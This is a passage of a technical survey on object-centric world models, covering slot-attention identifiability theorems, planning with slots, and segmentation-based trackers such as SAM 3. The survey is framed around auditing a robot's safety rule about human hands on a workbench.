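An additive generator can represent two lamps lighting the same patch of bench, but not a shadow, because a shadow multiplies the light that reaches the patch. If a and b describe different objects, the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂a∂b of an additive generator f is zero at every pixel, whereas for the product f = ab it is 1.

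Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, since log(ab) = log a + log b, and the theorem allows a known invertible transformation of this kind. But the logged pixels fail the theorem's assumption of "sufficient nonlinearity", which requires the first and second derivatives of all the f_k together to be linearly independent. The logged pixels are log a, 2 log a, log a + log b and 2 log b, and a decoder could reproduce them all by adding the contributions of two mixed slots, log a + log b and log a − log b.

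The original films pass this test because of their folds. If the slots held the mixtures u = a + b and v = a − b, pixel 2 would be (u + v)²/4, which contains the product uv/2. An additive decoder can't generate that product. The general proof similarly shows that mixing objects across slots creates products that such a decoder can't generate.

Lachapelle and colleagues extend the result from small neighbourhoods to all training scenes by assuming that each f_k is invertible and that the scenes form one connected set. Without the second assumption, hands might appear only at the far left or far right of the bench, and a model could put them in slot 1 on the left and slot 2 on the right.

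Lachapelle and colleagues ran experiments on images of two moving balls. When the balls could move in two dimensions independently of each other, the additive decoder scored 92.2 out of 100 for matching slots to balls, compared with 53.9 for an ordinary decoder. Both reconstructed the images well. However, they had removed every image in which one ball hid part of the other, because an additive decoder can't represent occlusion. Their theorem also doesn't cover the usual slot decoders, whose masks compete for each pixel and so aren't additive.

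### Objects that interact

Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) generalise both results in *Interaction Asymmetry*. They assume that the parts of one object interact in a more complex way than different objects do. Every mixed derivative of order n + 1 across different objects must be zero, and it must be impossible to divide any single object into two parts for which the same is true. Setting n = 0 gives the 2023 theorem on compositional generators, and n = 1 covers additive generators.

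The new case is n = 2, which allows products such as ab. The idea of the proof is that a model with only simple interactions between slots can't split an object across slots and still reproduce the object's more complex internal interactions. Our films would need a third layer somewhere, because the third derivatives of a and a² are zero.

Even then, it isn't clear that the theorem, as printed, covers the shadow. It also requires the ranks of different slots' derivatives to be additive. In the main text's version for n = 2, the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂a∂b belongs to both slots, so the ranks can be additive only if that derivative is zero. This may be a slip in the notation, since the n = 2 case is meant to allow such interactions.

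A moving shadow is harder to handle. If a hand at position p lets a share s(p) of the light reach a mug of brightness b, the pixel's brightness is b · s(p). Differentiating this twice with respect to p and once with respect to b gives s″(p), which isn't zero across the soft edge of a shadow. The n = 2 theorem doesn't cover this third-order interaction.

Enforcing these conditions exactly is practical only for very small problems, so Brady and colleagues (2024) approximated them by penalising unnecessary latent capacity and pixels that attend to several slots. They tested this on a transformer autoencoder, using an interaction score that equals 100 when each pixel depends on only one slot. The penalties raised the score from 57.0 to 95.0 on simple sprites and from 54.8 to 83.8 on CLEVR6, where objects cast shadows and reflections. Slot Attention with separately decoded slots scored 95.3 on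 CLEVR6 but didn't reproduce the reflections, so a perfect score isn't the right target for such scenes.

### Restricting the slots instead of the generator

Kori, Locatello and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiable Object-Centric Representation Learning via Probabilistic Slot Attention*, put most of their assumptions on the distribution of the slots. Their method turns each slot into a Gaussian with a mean μ_k, a variance σ_k² and a weight π_k. Patch n, with key k(n), goes to slot k in proportion to

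π_k · N(k(n); q(μ_k), σ_k²)

The Gaussians from all training images form one large mixture, and the slots are assumed to come from it. The decoder must be piecewise affine, meaning it consists of linear pieces with shifts. It must also satisfy a weaker form of the requirement that different slots produce different images.

Under these assumptions, two models f₁ and f₂ that generate the same distribution of images have slots related by

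f₁⁻¹(x) = P( f₂⁻¹(x) · H + c )

where P reorders the slots, H is a linear map and c is a shift. The proof relies on the fact that affine maps turn Gaussians into other Gaussians, so two mixtures that explain the same images must match component by component.

This result compares two models with each other. It connects the slots to true objects only if the real scene also has the assumed form. It would still be useful to an auditor, because a readout built for one trained copy could work on a retrained copy after a linear correction.

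In a test on two-dimensional points from five clusters, slots from different runs had a correlation of 0.93 after alignment, where 1 would be exact agreement. On CLEVR, the correlation was 0.66, compared with 0.56 for standard Slot Attention. The theoretical advantage brought little improvement in masks on real photographs. On PASCAL VOC, Kori and colleagues reached a mean best overlap (mBO) of 40.5, compared with 40.0 for standard Slot Attention with masks from the same source.

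*LinSlot* (2026) uses a similar mixture assumption to identify the separate attributes inside a slot, up to order, scale and shift. This could help with readouts, but it doesn't prove that the slot holds one object.

### Where real video breaks the assumptions

When a box completely hides a hand, moving the hand changes no pixel. The generator is then not invertible, and no encoder can recover the hand's position from that frame. *iSEE* (2026) proposes pausing a hidden object's slot until the object reappears, much as TSA does. Pausing a slot uses earlier frames, whereas these theorems treat each image separately. Partial occlusion also breaks compositionality, because pixels along the border depend on both objects.

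Reflections have the same effect as shadows. Where a steel tray reflects a hand, the pixels depend on both objects. If the camera adjusts its exposure when a white sleeve enters the picture, nearly every pixel depends on the sleeve.

Contact causes a different problem when two objects, such as a gripper and a screwdriver, always move as one, so their positions never vary separately. The 2023 theorem on compositional generators requires every combination of object properties to be possible. Lachapelle and colleagues relax this considerably, but they still require the training scenes to fill a region with as many dimensions as there are properties. Neither theorem therefore applies to the gripper and screwdriver as two objects.

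A hand and its forearm always have this problem, because the position of one constrains that of the other. A proof might then guarantee one slot for both, and training on new camera views might also put them in one slot. Trained models may still split such an object across slots, as Mosbach and colleagues found with their robot.

The theorems also assume a fixed number of objects, but hands enter and leave the bench. Probabilistic slot attention can switch off slots whose weight π_k falls below a threshold, but this is a practical addition that is not part of the proof. Two hands that look alike break the invertibility assumption, as do the identical balls that Mansouri and colleagues describe.

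Finally, training never reaches the optimum. The theorems on generators require perfect reconstruction and don't bound how much mixing a small error allows. Suppose a hand covers 0.1% of the pixels in 1% of the frames, and the model erases it with a squared error of 0.25 per pixel. This adds only 0.0000025 to the average loss, so a model with almost no loss could miss every hand.

### Can approximate assumptions still help?

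Defenders of this work can reply that the assumptions don't have to hold exactly to be useful. Brady and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that practical scenes will violate their assumptions to various degrees. They trained MONet, Slot Attention and an additive autoencoder on sprites, using slots larger than the theorem allows, and the models generally identified objects better as their reconstruction error and contrast fell.

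This is a good argument for using the theorems to design models. They explain why spare capacity is a risk and suggest penalties that engineers can test. But a correlation measured on sprites doesn't bound the error in workbench scenes. In the same experiment, slots also contained some information about objects they weren't matched to, though the decoder apparently didn't use it. So trained models do seem to have the kind of mixing that attention masks can't reveal.

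### A guarantee for training, a certificate for a frame

Even if its assumptions held, a theorem would give an auditor only a conditional statement about the scenes covered by training. The auditor needs a statement about one frame and one trained encoder, for example that slot 4 depends only on the hand in this image. To derive that from the theorem, the auditor would have to know that the frame belongs to the covered scenes and that training met the theorem's conditions.

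Some of the results extend to new combinations. Lachapelle and colleagues trained on images in which the two balls were never both in the upper half, and their additive decoder could still generate images with both balls there. By analogy, an additive model might handle the earlier case of a hand next to a screwdriver. The guarantee doesn't cover a blue glove that appears in no training image, because the glove is a new object.

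A certificate would require verifying the trained encoder, which nobody seems to have done for slots. An auditor could instead measure the decoder's contrast on a particular frame to see which slots affect the hand's pixels. This may take too much memory for large models. Kori and colleagues estimate at least 125 GB of GPU memory for a network with 500,000 parameters and a batch of 32 images. The measurement also covers only the decoder, so it would miss a mug's position that is stored in the hand's slot but not used by the decoder. The earlier test, which paints over everything outside the hand's region, would show whether such information affects the position readout.

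## Do badly matched slots spoil prediction and planning?

Badly matched slots make planning less successful, but sometimes only slightly. In one experiment, a planner reached its goal 85% of the time with slots that visibly broke objects apart. An auditor therefore can't safely infer from a robot's good performance that its slots match objects, and the theorems don't establish this for real video either.

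### Same planner, different slots

Nam and colleagues say that the quality of the slot encoder can limit Causal-JEPA's performance, but their planning tests used only one slot encoder. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* varied the encoder by using copies of SlotContrast saved at different points in training, so the slots ranged from poor to good. It kept the dynamics model's design and the planner the same.

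The planner looked for actions that would make the predicted slots match the slots of a goal image. In each of 30 rounds, it sampled 300 action sequences and used the best 30 as the basis for the next round. For K slots, the cost it tried to minimise was:

J = (1/K) Σ_k ‖ẑ_k − g_k‖²

Here ẑ_k is predicted slot k and g_k is the same slot in the goal image.

On Push-T, an attempt succeeded if the pusher and the block had a combined position error below 20 pixels and the block was within 20° of its goal angle. Random actions succeeded 2% of the time. Success rose almost linearly with slot quality, with a correlation of 0.96 for FG-ARI and 0.94 for mBO. The gains levelled off among the best encoders, whose scores on both measures hardly differed.

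This is good evidence that better slots help planning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of giving each object one slot. The later copies had trained longer, so they may also have stored positions more accurately. The study computed both scores over whole videos, so fewer identity swaps would raise them too.

The second task, OGBench-Cube, gave a weaker result. A simulated robot arm had to bring a cube within 4 cm of a target. The slot scores started high, and success levelled off early. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* attributes this to the large, easily segmented arm, which affects the scores far more than the small cube does. That explanation fits FG-ARI better than mBO, because mBO weights all objects equally. The task also leaves less room for improvement, because random actions already succeed 48% of the time.

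### Two ways to reach 85%

The most useful comparison for an audit is between SlotContrast and VideoSAUR. On Push-T, SlotContrast keeps the pusher and the block in separate slots, while VideoSAUR splits objects across slots and mixes them with the background.

*Better Slots, Better Worlds* tested both encoders with and without two aids that Causal-JEPA uses. One is proprioception, the robot's own measurement of its state. The other is a training task in which some slots are hidden and the model reconstructs them. The table gives percentage success rates on Push-T, averaged over three random seeds.

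| Encoder | Proprioception | No slots hidden | One hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | yes | 85.3 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| SlotContrast | no | 84.7 | 72.0 | 34.0 |
| VideoSAUR | yes | 73.3 | 85.3 | 83.3 |
| VideoSAUR | no | 74.7 | 52.0 | 49.3 |

VideoSAUR with both aids reached 85.3%, and SlotContrast with neither reached 84.7%. If each seed covered the 50 test goals, the difference is one success in 150 attempts. An auditor who saw only these two numbers couldn't tell which model had a slot for the block. Even without the aids, VideoSAUR reached 74.7%, so its poor slots lowered its success rate by about 10 points compared with SlotContrast.

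A low success rate is also a poor guide to the quality of the slots. Planning with the same SlotContrast encoder reached 84.7% success in one setup, but only 34.0% when two slots were hidden during training and the model had no proprioception.

The table also shows a gain similar to the one Nam and colleagues got from hiding objects on Push-T, but only for VideoSAUR with proprioception, where success rose from 73.3% to 85.3%. Without proprioception, hiding one slot lowered VideoSAUR's success to 52.0%. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* suggests that hidden-slot training relies on proprioception as a shortcut rather than on visible interactions between objects.

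The cost J helps explain how a planner can work with fragmented slots. If one slot holds the left half of the block and another holds the right half, both match the goal once the block is in place, so the planner doesn't have to represent the two halves as one object.

Merging objects into one slot is more likely to cause planning errors. Suppose the pusher and the block share a slot that stores only their average position. If the goal places the pusher at 20 cm and the block at 40 cm, the average is 30 cm. A prediction with the pusher at 25 cm and the block at 35 cm has the same average, so its cost is zero even though both are in the wrong place. If the model also receives the pusher's position (proprioception), it can compute the block's position from the average. In the experiment, VideoSAUR benefited from proprioception only when combined with hidden-slot training, so the model apparently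 has to learn to use this information.

Proprioception can't compensate in the same way for a badly represented hand on the bench, because the hand has no sensor connected to the robot. A high success rate could come from accurate knowledge of the gripper, so it may be weak evidence that the hand is represented well.

A robot can also succeed with slots that have no lasting identity. *DynaSlots* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained robot policies on slots computed from 3D point clouds. It starts each frame's slots from the previous frame's. Removing this link lowered success by about 12 points on each of two simulated benchmarks, from 80.8% and 88.0%. Using eight slots instead of six, which fragmented the scenes, lowered it by only about 3 points.

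The link between frames clearly matters, but it only has to last for two frames, because the slots start afresh each time the policy chooses actions. Li and colleagues also state that their slots need not correspond one-to-one with physical objects. Such slots are enough for manipulation, but a rule about a part that stays hot for a minute needs a slot that follows the same part for much longer.

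### Changing colours, cameras and shapes

One argument for slots is that a model that represents objects separately should perform better when one of them changes. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* tested this by training models on one version of each task, then changing one factor at a time. It compared its SlotContrast model with two scene-level models, DINO-WM and LeWorldModel.

When objects on Push-T changed colour, the slot model kept the highest success rate, DINO-WM's fell moderately, and LeWorldModel's collapsed. Changing the background colour was hard for all three. On OGBench-Cube, the slot model and DINO-WM stayed close to their normal success rates under every change tested. LeWorldModel fell nearly to the level of random actions when the floor changed colour or the camera turned by 5°.

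DINO-WM has no slots, so slots can't be the main reason for this robustness. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* credits the pretrained image features that DINO-WM and the slot model both use. LeWorldModel, by contrast, learns its features from the task recordings alone. The slot model's small lead on Push-T may not come from its slots either, because it used DINOv3 features while DINO-WM used the older DINOv2.

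Every model failed when an object's shape changed. A new shape makes contact at different points, so a push that turned the block one way may now turn it another. Even a perfect slot for the new object wouldn't solve this, because the problem is predicting motion. Some models may do better, as Slot-JEPA did with an unfamiliar block.

On the bench, a blue glove is similar to the colour changes in these tests, and a new tool is similar to the shape changes. The tests measured planning success, so they don't show whether the slots still matched objects after each change. The results in the first table are a good reason to measure that separately.

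### The frames before contact

Many safety rules concern the moments around contact. A distance rule matters most when the gripper is close to a hand, and a contamination rule depends on what the gripper touches. Slots that are accurate while objects are far apart may be unreliable at these moments.

*When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (Ferraro, Nakano and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this in DLPWM, a model that represents a scene as a set of particles. Each particle stores its image position, depth, scale, transparency and appearance separately, so an auditor could read its position directly instead of training a readout.

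DLPWM produced images about as well as DreamerV3 or better. On a task with objects of several shapes and colours, its reconstructions had a perceptual error (LPIPS, where lower is better) of 0.066, against 0.102 for DreamerV3. Over 15 predicted steps, the errors were similar, at 0.110 for DLPWM and 0.122 for DreamerV3. DLPWM also handled unfamiliar combinations of shape and colour.

Policies trained on DLPWM were nevertheless worse than DreamerV3's. In a cube-lifting task, the DLPWM policies learned to reach the cube within the first 100,000 steps but struggled to grasp and lift it. Ferraro and colleagues trained each version of the policy with two random seeds.

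They then examined how each object's latents changed around 39 contacts in 10 test episodes. The position, scale and appearance values began to change in the ten frames before the arm touched the object. The object should not have moved yet, so the arm's approach seems to have disturbed its representation.

If this happened on the bench at ten frames a second, with the gripper moving at 20 cm/s, the disturbance would begin when the gripper was 20 cm away. The position readout would become less reliable just as the distance rule began to apply. An auditor would need the error in centimetres at each distance, which an average over the whole recording would hide.

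The early change may have other explanations. The arm may have partly hidden the object from the camera, which can shift the object's apparent centre even in a model that separates objects well. With about four contacts per episode, some frames before one contact may also have come shortly after another.

Ferraro and colleagues hypothesize that this disturbance is linked to the poor policies. They didn't test this, for example by giving the policy undisturbed latents during contact and checking whether it learned to grasp. The world model also continued to train while the policy learned, which was another reason the policy's inputs kept changing.

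Contact may not disturb every slot model. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* shows SlotContrast masks that separate the gripper from the cube even during a grasp. But these are selected images, and a slot's contents can change while its mask still looks right.

As a remedy, Ferraro and colleagues propose giving the policy a running average of each slot along with its current value. This might suit a policy, but an auditor shouldn't read positions from the average alone, because it lags behind moving objects. If each update combines 80% of the previous average with 20% of the new value, the averaged position of a steadily moving hand is four frames behind. For a hand moving at half a metre per second, filmed at ten frames a second, that is 20 cm, the whole safety distance.

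### Crediting an action to the wrong slot

A model can predict well and still be wrong about which object an action affects. If a worker in the training recordings usually reached in as the gripper opened, a model could learn that opening the gripper makes a hand appear. Its predictions would be accurate as long as the worker kept the habit.

*Do-JEPA* (Resani and Shi, 2026) tested this in a synthetic system with four objects and three nuisance variables. Each had its own perfectly matched slot by design, so binding errors couldn't explain any failure. Every action directly affected one object. During training, the nuisance variables nearly always changed along with the action, and the test reversed that relationship.

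A model that had to send each action to a small number of slots chose a nuisance slot in every test case. Resani and Shi then trained a model on paired simulations, which they ran from the same saved state with and without the action. They used the slots that differed immediately as the training signal. This model identified the right object in 99.95% of cases.

Resani and Shi conclude that prediction error doesn't show where an action enters. The model with the lowest error in their comparison had no mechanism for assigning an action to a slot, so choosing by error would have meant choosing a model that couldn't be used to find where the action enters. Error was still informative on the reversed test, where the models that assigned the action to nuisance slots had about 2.5 times the error of the one that assigned it correctly. That gap might not appear in recordings that preserve the worker's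 habit.

Paired simulation needs a simulator that can return to exactly the same state. An engineer can't reset a real person at the bench this way, though a simulated bench could reveal some of the same mistakes.

### Drift over long predictions

The planner in *Better Slots, Better Worlds* predicted only five steps ahead, each covering five simulator steps. Errors accumulate over longer predictions. *SlotFormer* (2022) reduced this problem by training the model on its own predicted slots.

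Training this way hasn't removed the problem. In *MOSH-WM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave three slot models six frames of simple synthetic video and had them predict the next 30. The table shows the perceptual error of the predicted images.

| Model | Average, first 10 frames | Average, all 30 frames | Frame 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlotFormer | 0.054 | 0.114 | 0.206 |
| SAVi-dyn | 0.056 | 0.120 | 0.207 |
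| MOSH-WM | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.174 |

SlotFormer and SAVi-dyn, a predictor based on SAVi, increasingly changed the colour, shape or relative position of objects. If a predicted hand gradually loses its shape, the class readout may no longer classify it as a hand.

Positions drifted fairly little on average. The error in an object's centre at frame 30 was 0.0106 for SlotFormer and 0.0096 for MOSH-WM. If these are fractions of the image width, they are about 1.5 cm and 1.3 cm on a bench 1.4 m wide. That would be accurate enough for the bench rule, but both figures are only averages over plain scenes.

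MOSH-WM reduces drift by separating motion from appearance. It computes a position-like state Q from each slot's mask and a momentum-like state P from the change in Q. It then predicts the next Q and P using both an ordinary network and a learned energy function. Appearance is kept in a separate record. When Wang and colleagues made the model re-encode this state during prediction instead of carrying it forward, its slot error at frame 30 rose from 0.026 to 0.070.

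Contact was again one of the harder cases. On Physion, a set of simulated physical interactions, MOSH-WM's slot error after 30 predicted steps was 0.055 for collisions and 0.028 for scenes where objects support one another. All of these results come from single training runs, and Wang and colleagues didn't test control or planning.

A slot may also drift from one object to another. Slots already track objects unreliably in video that the model can see. On YouTube-VIS, Tran and colleagues measured an IDF1 tracking score of 8.7 out of 100 for SlotContrast and 28.7 for their own model.

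Good scores on observed video also don't show that a model can predict motion. *Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning* (2026) replaced SlotContrast's learned predictor with copying the previous frame's slots. FG-ARI on YouTube-VIS was 36.6 with copying and 36.3 with the predictor. During planning, when no new frames correct the slots, copying would predict that a moving hand stays where it is.

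The most direct measurement of identity during prediction comes from Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Inertial Video World Models*. Their model, InertialWorld, has 16 "carriers", which are learned regions that move through the scene with stored content. The test compares each carrier's vector c_i at predicted frame t with all 16 starting vectors, and counts how often the closest is its own:

ID(t) = (1/16) · |{ i : argmax_j cos(c_i(t), c_j(0)) = i }|

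On 35 robot recordings, this share was still 100% after 64 predicted frames, twice the longest sequence used in training. The average similarity between a carrier and its own starting vector fell from 0.92 over the first 32 frames to 0.68 at frame 64, but the carriers remained easy to tell apart.

This shows that the model can make long predictions without mixing up its internal labels. It doesn't show that each label stays on the same object, because the test compares carriers only with their own earlier states. A carrier would still pass if it kept the stored appearance of a hand while its predicted position moved onto a mug. Gao and colleagues also don't claim that a carrier represents a whole object.

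No one seems to have published a count of how often predicted slots move from one true object to another. An engineer could get one by running the same actions in the world model and in a simulator, which records where every object is, then checking at each step which true object each predicted mask overlaps most. Frames just before and during contact should have their own count, because an average over a whole run could hide a swap that happens only when the gripper reaches the hand.

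## Would segmentation models supply better units than slots?

Many of the failures described so far begin when slot attention divides an image badly. Segmentation models, which learn to outline objects from large collections of masks, divide images much more accurately. A world model can start from their masks instead, which improves the units in the current frame, but the dynamics model can still blur those units together when it predicts later frames.

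Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, argue for replacing slots with segmentation models. They propose using a pretrained segmenter to separate objects in the image itself, then encoding each object on its own. They conclude that the goal of obtaining separate object representations "has been largely achieved", because segmenters already find objects better than slot models do.

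They compared three slot models with two segmenters on still images from the synthetic MOVi datasets. FT-DINOSAUR is a version of DINOSAUR in which Didolkar and colleagues trained the encoder along with the slots. The segmenters were HQES (High-Quality Entity Segmentation), trained on about 151,000 images, and SAM (Segment Anything Model), trained on 11 million. Neither was trained on MOVi.

| Model | MOVi-C FG-ARI | MOVi-C mBO | MOVi-E FG-ARI | MOVi-E mBO |
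|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion | 66.9 | 43.6 | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| DINOSAUR | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
| HQES | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

Segmentation models lead slot models by the most on mBO. On FG-ARI, slot models have since nearly caught up, with SlotCurri scoring 84.9 on single MOVi-E frames. But the comparison covers only synthetic still images, so it does not yet show whether "largely achieved" also holds for tracking a hand in video.

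### Encoding one object at a time

Rubinstein and colleagues also tested whether separated objects are useful, with a procedure called OCCAM (Object-Centric Classification with Applied Masks). For each mask, OCCAM greys out everything outside it, crops the image to the object, then enlarges and encodes the crop. It then picks the mask that seems to hold the main object and classifies that object.

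The test images have misleading surroundings, such as water birds shown against land. The table shows results with CLIP, a pretrained network that matches images to text. The Waterbirds and UrbanCars figures are accuracies on the worst-scoring group of images, and the others are ordinary accuracies.

| Masks | How OCCAM picks the main object | Waterbirds | ImageNet-9 | ImageNet-D | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
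| None | – | 83.6 | 91.9 | 17.6 | 87.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | classifier's certainty | 83.8 | 84.0 | 52.4 | 95.2 |
| HQES | classifier's certainty | 86.8 | 88.6 | 60.4 | 95.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | true label | 92.1 | 93.8 | 57.7 | 98.4 |
| HQES | true label | 96.0 | 95.2 | 68.0 | 100.0 |

In the last two rows, OCCAM chooses the mask that gives the correct label the highest probability, so each extra mask is another chance to classify the image correctly. Rubinstein and colleagues use this setting to measure mask quality, don't propose it for practical use, and acknowledge that selecting the relevant object is still a challenge. When OCCAM chooses the mask by the classifier's certainty instead, HQES masks lower accuracy on ImageNet-9 from 91.9 to 88.6.

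The bench rule covers every hand, so it doesn't need a main object. The useful part of OCCAM for an auditor is the grey background, which replaces the pixels outside the hand's mask before the image reaches the encoder. The hand's vector therefore can't contain the colour of a mug elsewhere on the bench. Slots lack this guarantee because the patch features they collect already mix information from across the image. Some information can still leak through the mask's outline, since the segmenter computed it from the whole picture.

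Cropping and enlarging also remove the object's position and size, which an auditor then has to take from the mask.

### How SAM 3 follows a hand

A bench monitor needs identities as well as masks. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from Meta that takes a short phrase, such as "hand", and returns a mask and an identity for every match in an image or short video. Its predecessor, SAM 2, needed a click or box for each object. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) illustrates the difference with an orchard, where SAM 3 finds all the apples from one text prompt.

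For each frame I(t) and prompt P, SAM 3 computes:

M̂(t) = propagate(M(t−1))

O(t) = detect(I(t), P)

M(t) = match_and_update(M̂(t), O(t))

The tracker moves the previous masks M(t−1) to their likely new places, using a memory of frames in which each object was clearly visible. Separately, the detector searches the new frame for anything that fits the prompt. SAM 3 then pairs the two sets of masks by overlap and gives any unpaired detection a new identity. Periodically, it replaces the tracker's masks with confident detections, which keeps small tracking errors from building up.

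SAM 3's detector multiplies the probability that a concept appears anywhere in the frame by the probability that a particular region matches it, given that it appears. Suppose two gloved hands have match scores of 0.9 and 0.8, but the gloves lower the presence score, which both hands share, to 0.5. The final scores are then 0.45 and 0.40, and both hands fall below the 0.5 cut-off that Carion and colleagues use in their benchmark. An auditor therefore can't assume that SAM 3 misses each hand independently.

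SAM 3 also suppresses a track if the detector repeatedly fails to confirm it. This removes false objects, but it could also remove the track of a hand that stays behind a box, which would leave nothing for the bench formula to check.

### Crowded scenes and occlusion

SAM 3 scored a mean average precision (mAP) of 60.5 on OVIS, the collection of crowded videos described earlier. This measure normally compares whole predicted tracks with the true ones, so poor masks and identity swaps both lower it. When Carion and colleagues replaced the tracker with a simpler method that links detections from frame to frame, the score fell to 55.1. On the less crowded YouTube-VIS 2021, the same change lowered the score only from 57.4 to 56.5, so the tracker seems to matter more in crowded videos.

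TSA, the best slot model in the earlier OVIS comparison, had an IDF1 of 36.9. This score can't be compared directly with SAM 3's mAP, because the metrics differ and SAM 3 receives the names of the objects it has to find.

MOSEv2 is a harder test, with heavy occlusion and objects that disappear and return. The model receives an object's mask at the start and has to follow that object. SAM 3 scored 60.3 on MOSEv2, compared with 47.9 for SAM 2.1. On DAVIS 2017, an older and easier benchmark, SAM 3 scored 92.2. Following an object through occlusion is still difficult.

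Carion and colleagues also had people do the video task. On three sets of videos, SAM 3's tracking scores were 82% to 89% of the human ones. Some of the remaining error comes from ambiguous phrases, since people can disagree about whether "mirror" includes the frame. None of these scores counts identity swaps separately, so an engineer would have to count the swaps on footage from the bench.

These results date from November 2025, and newer trackers may have surpassed them. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, published in September 2026, describes no later member of the Segment Anything family. It studies adversarial attacks, deliberate changes to an image that make a network fail, so an audit can't assume the segmenter's output is reliable.

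Clip length and object count are also practical limits. Carion and colleagues define the video task for clips of up to 30 seconds, but the rule about the hot part needs an identity to last for 60 seconds. SAM 3 runs in nearly real time on video only up to about five objects, and a gripper and four hands already reach that number.

### OC-STORM: a few outlined frames

A tracker only describes the objects a camera has recorded. To plan, a robot also needs a model that predicts what those objects will do. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a model for video games, called OC-STORM.

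A person outlines the important objects in about 6 to 12 frames. A frozen video segmenter, usually Cutie, then finds the same objects in new frames and produces one vector for each. A transformer predicts the next vectors by alternating between attention across objects and attention over each object's history. It also receives a 64 × 64 pixel copy of the whole frame.

STORM, which is OC-STORM without the object vectors, tends to reconstruct large backgrounds well but omit small, important objects. In the game *Hollow Knight*, it reproduced the scenery but not the opponent. OC-STORM learned faster in that game and did better against most opponents.

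Zhang and colleagues also ran tests on 26 Atari games, with 100,000 frames of training on each. The scores below are scaled so that random play is 0 and human play is 100. The third column covers the 13 games in which the segmenters could consistently find every object that matters.

| Input to STORM | Mean | Median | Objects findable | Other games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 114.2 | 42.5 | 147.7 | 80.8 |
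| Picture and Cutie vectors (OC-STORM) | 134.8 | 43.8 | 186.2 | 83.4 |
| Picture and SAM 2 vectors | 124.6 | 35.0 | 175.9 | 73.3 |
| Cutie masks | 107.2 | 35.5 | 142.4 | 72.0 |

OC-STORM improved on STORM in 18 games and did worse in 7. Most of the gain came from games where segmentation worked, as one would expect if the object vectors caused the improvement.

The masks are the easiest input to inspect, but they gave the lowest mean. Zhang and colleagues explain that shrinking masks to 64 × 64 pixels loses important detail and that noisy masks are hard to predict. At that resolution, each pixel would cover 2.2 cm of a bench 1.4 m wide. The vectors work better, but an auditor again needs a readout to interpret them.

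Cutie's vectors seem to contain positions. Zhang and colleagues trained a decoder to redraw frames of Atari Boxing from only the two players' vectors, and it put the players in roughly the right places and poses. They present this as qualitative evidence and don't report a position error.

The user fixes the number of objects for each game (two paddles and a ball for Pong), so an unexpected third hand on the bench would have no vector. Zhang and colleagues also report that Cutie and SAM 2 may fail to separate identical objects, which could be a problem with two bare hands.

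OC-STORM's copy of the whole picture is also a problem for auditors. The model needs it because object vectors represent walls and open spaces poorly. But a policy could then use the picture to avoid a hand whose object vector is wrong, so good behaviour would not show that the object vectors are accurate. Zhang and colleagues also trained versions without the picture, which would be better to test.

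In two games where object vectors were randomly blanked to imitate segmentation failures, performance improved as the blanking became rarer. Real failures may be harder to cope with because they can last for many frames.

### SCOUT: seven numbers per object

*SCOUT* (Raj and Xiao, 2026) avoids most of the readout problem by giving every object a box in metres. The robot rearranges a cluttered shelf to reveal a hidden object or bring one to the front. Each slot contains a centre μ with three coordinates, a size σ with three dimensions, and a probability p that the object exists.

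SCOUT computes these slots from up to five colour and depth views. A segmentation-based model supplies object masks and rough shapes, although in simulation the masks come from the simulator when available. Sixteen further slots can represent objects that no camera sees. For each possible push or pull, the world model predicts whether object i moves (m_i is 1 or 0) and how far:

μ_i(t+1) = μ_i(t) + m_i · Δμ_i

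Sizes and existence probabilities stay fixed. Ordinary geometry then determines whether one object blocks another, so an inspector can recompute the relation by hand. A language model suggests which objects to move, and a search uses the world model to look two actions ahead.

A system that fills in hidden space sometimes invents objects. Raj and Xiao handle these by fine-tuning the world model to predict zero movement for any slot that matches no real object. A false object then stays still instead of drifting through the predicted scene, though it may still block a free path. Objects the reconstruction misses are more dangerous, and this training can't restore them. In a separate test, the reconstruction found only 72.6% of hidden objects.

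In simulation, with 8 to 16 objects on the shelf, SCOUT completed 80.8% of tasks using only its initial views. Replacing its world model with ParticleFormer, which predicts the motion of a 3D point cloud, lowered the completion rate to 72.8%. With new camera views after every action, the rates were 86.3% with SCOUT's own world model and 82.3% with ParticleFormer.

Raj and Xiao also traced the causes of failure, which is easier when people can read the state. Errors in the hidden part of the scene caused failure in 7.6% of all attempts, wrong predictions of motion in 5.2%, clutter that the available moves couldn't clear in 4.8%, and poor choices by the search in 1.6%. Starting from the true geometry raised success to 87.8%.

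When SCOUT's predicted state showed a task as complete, the simulator agreed 91.7% of the time, so about one in twelve of these predictions was wrong. Audits of world models need this error rate but rarely include it. The conditions tested concerned visibility, access and placement, so the error rate for a rule about distance to a hand would have to be measured separately.

On a real robot, SCOUT succeeded in 12 of 20 trials. With so few trials, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from roughly 39% to 78%. The causes of failure included a slipping gripper and poor reconstructions in strong glare.

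The bench rule would be simple to write over SCOUT's boxes, but SCOUT assumes that only the robot's actions move anything during planning, so it can't predict a hand reaching in. It also leaves out orientation. Suppose the gripper's box extends 6 cm from its centre towards a hand, the hand's box extends 4 cm towards the gripper, and the centres are 30 cm apart. The gap is 20 cm. If the hand turns so that it extends 9 cm towards the gripper, the real gap is 15 cm, but the model still gives 20 cm because its box sizes are fixed.

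### MOSH-WM: motion from masks

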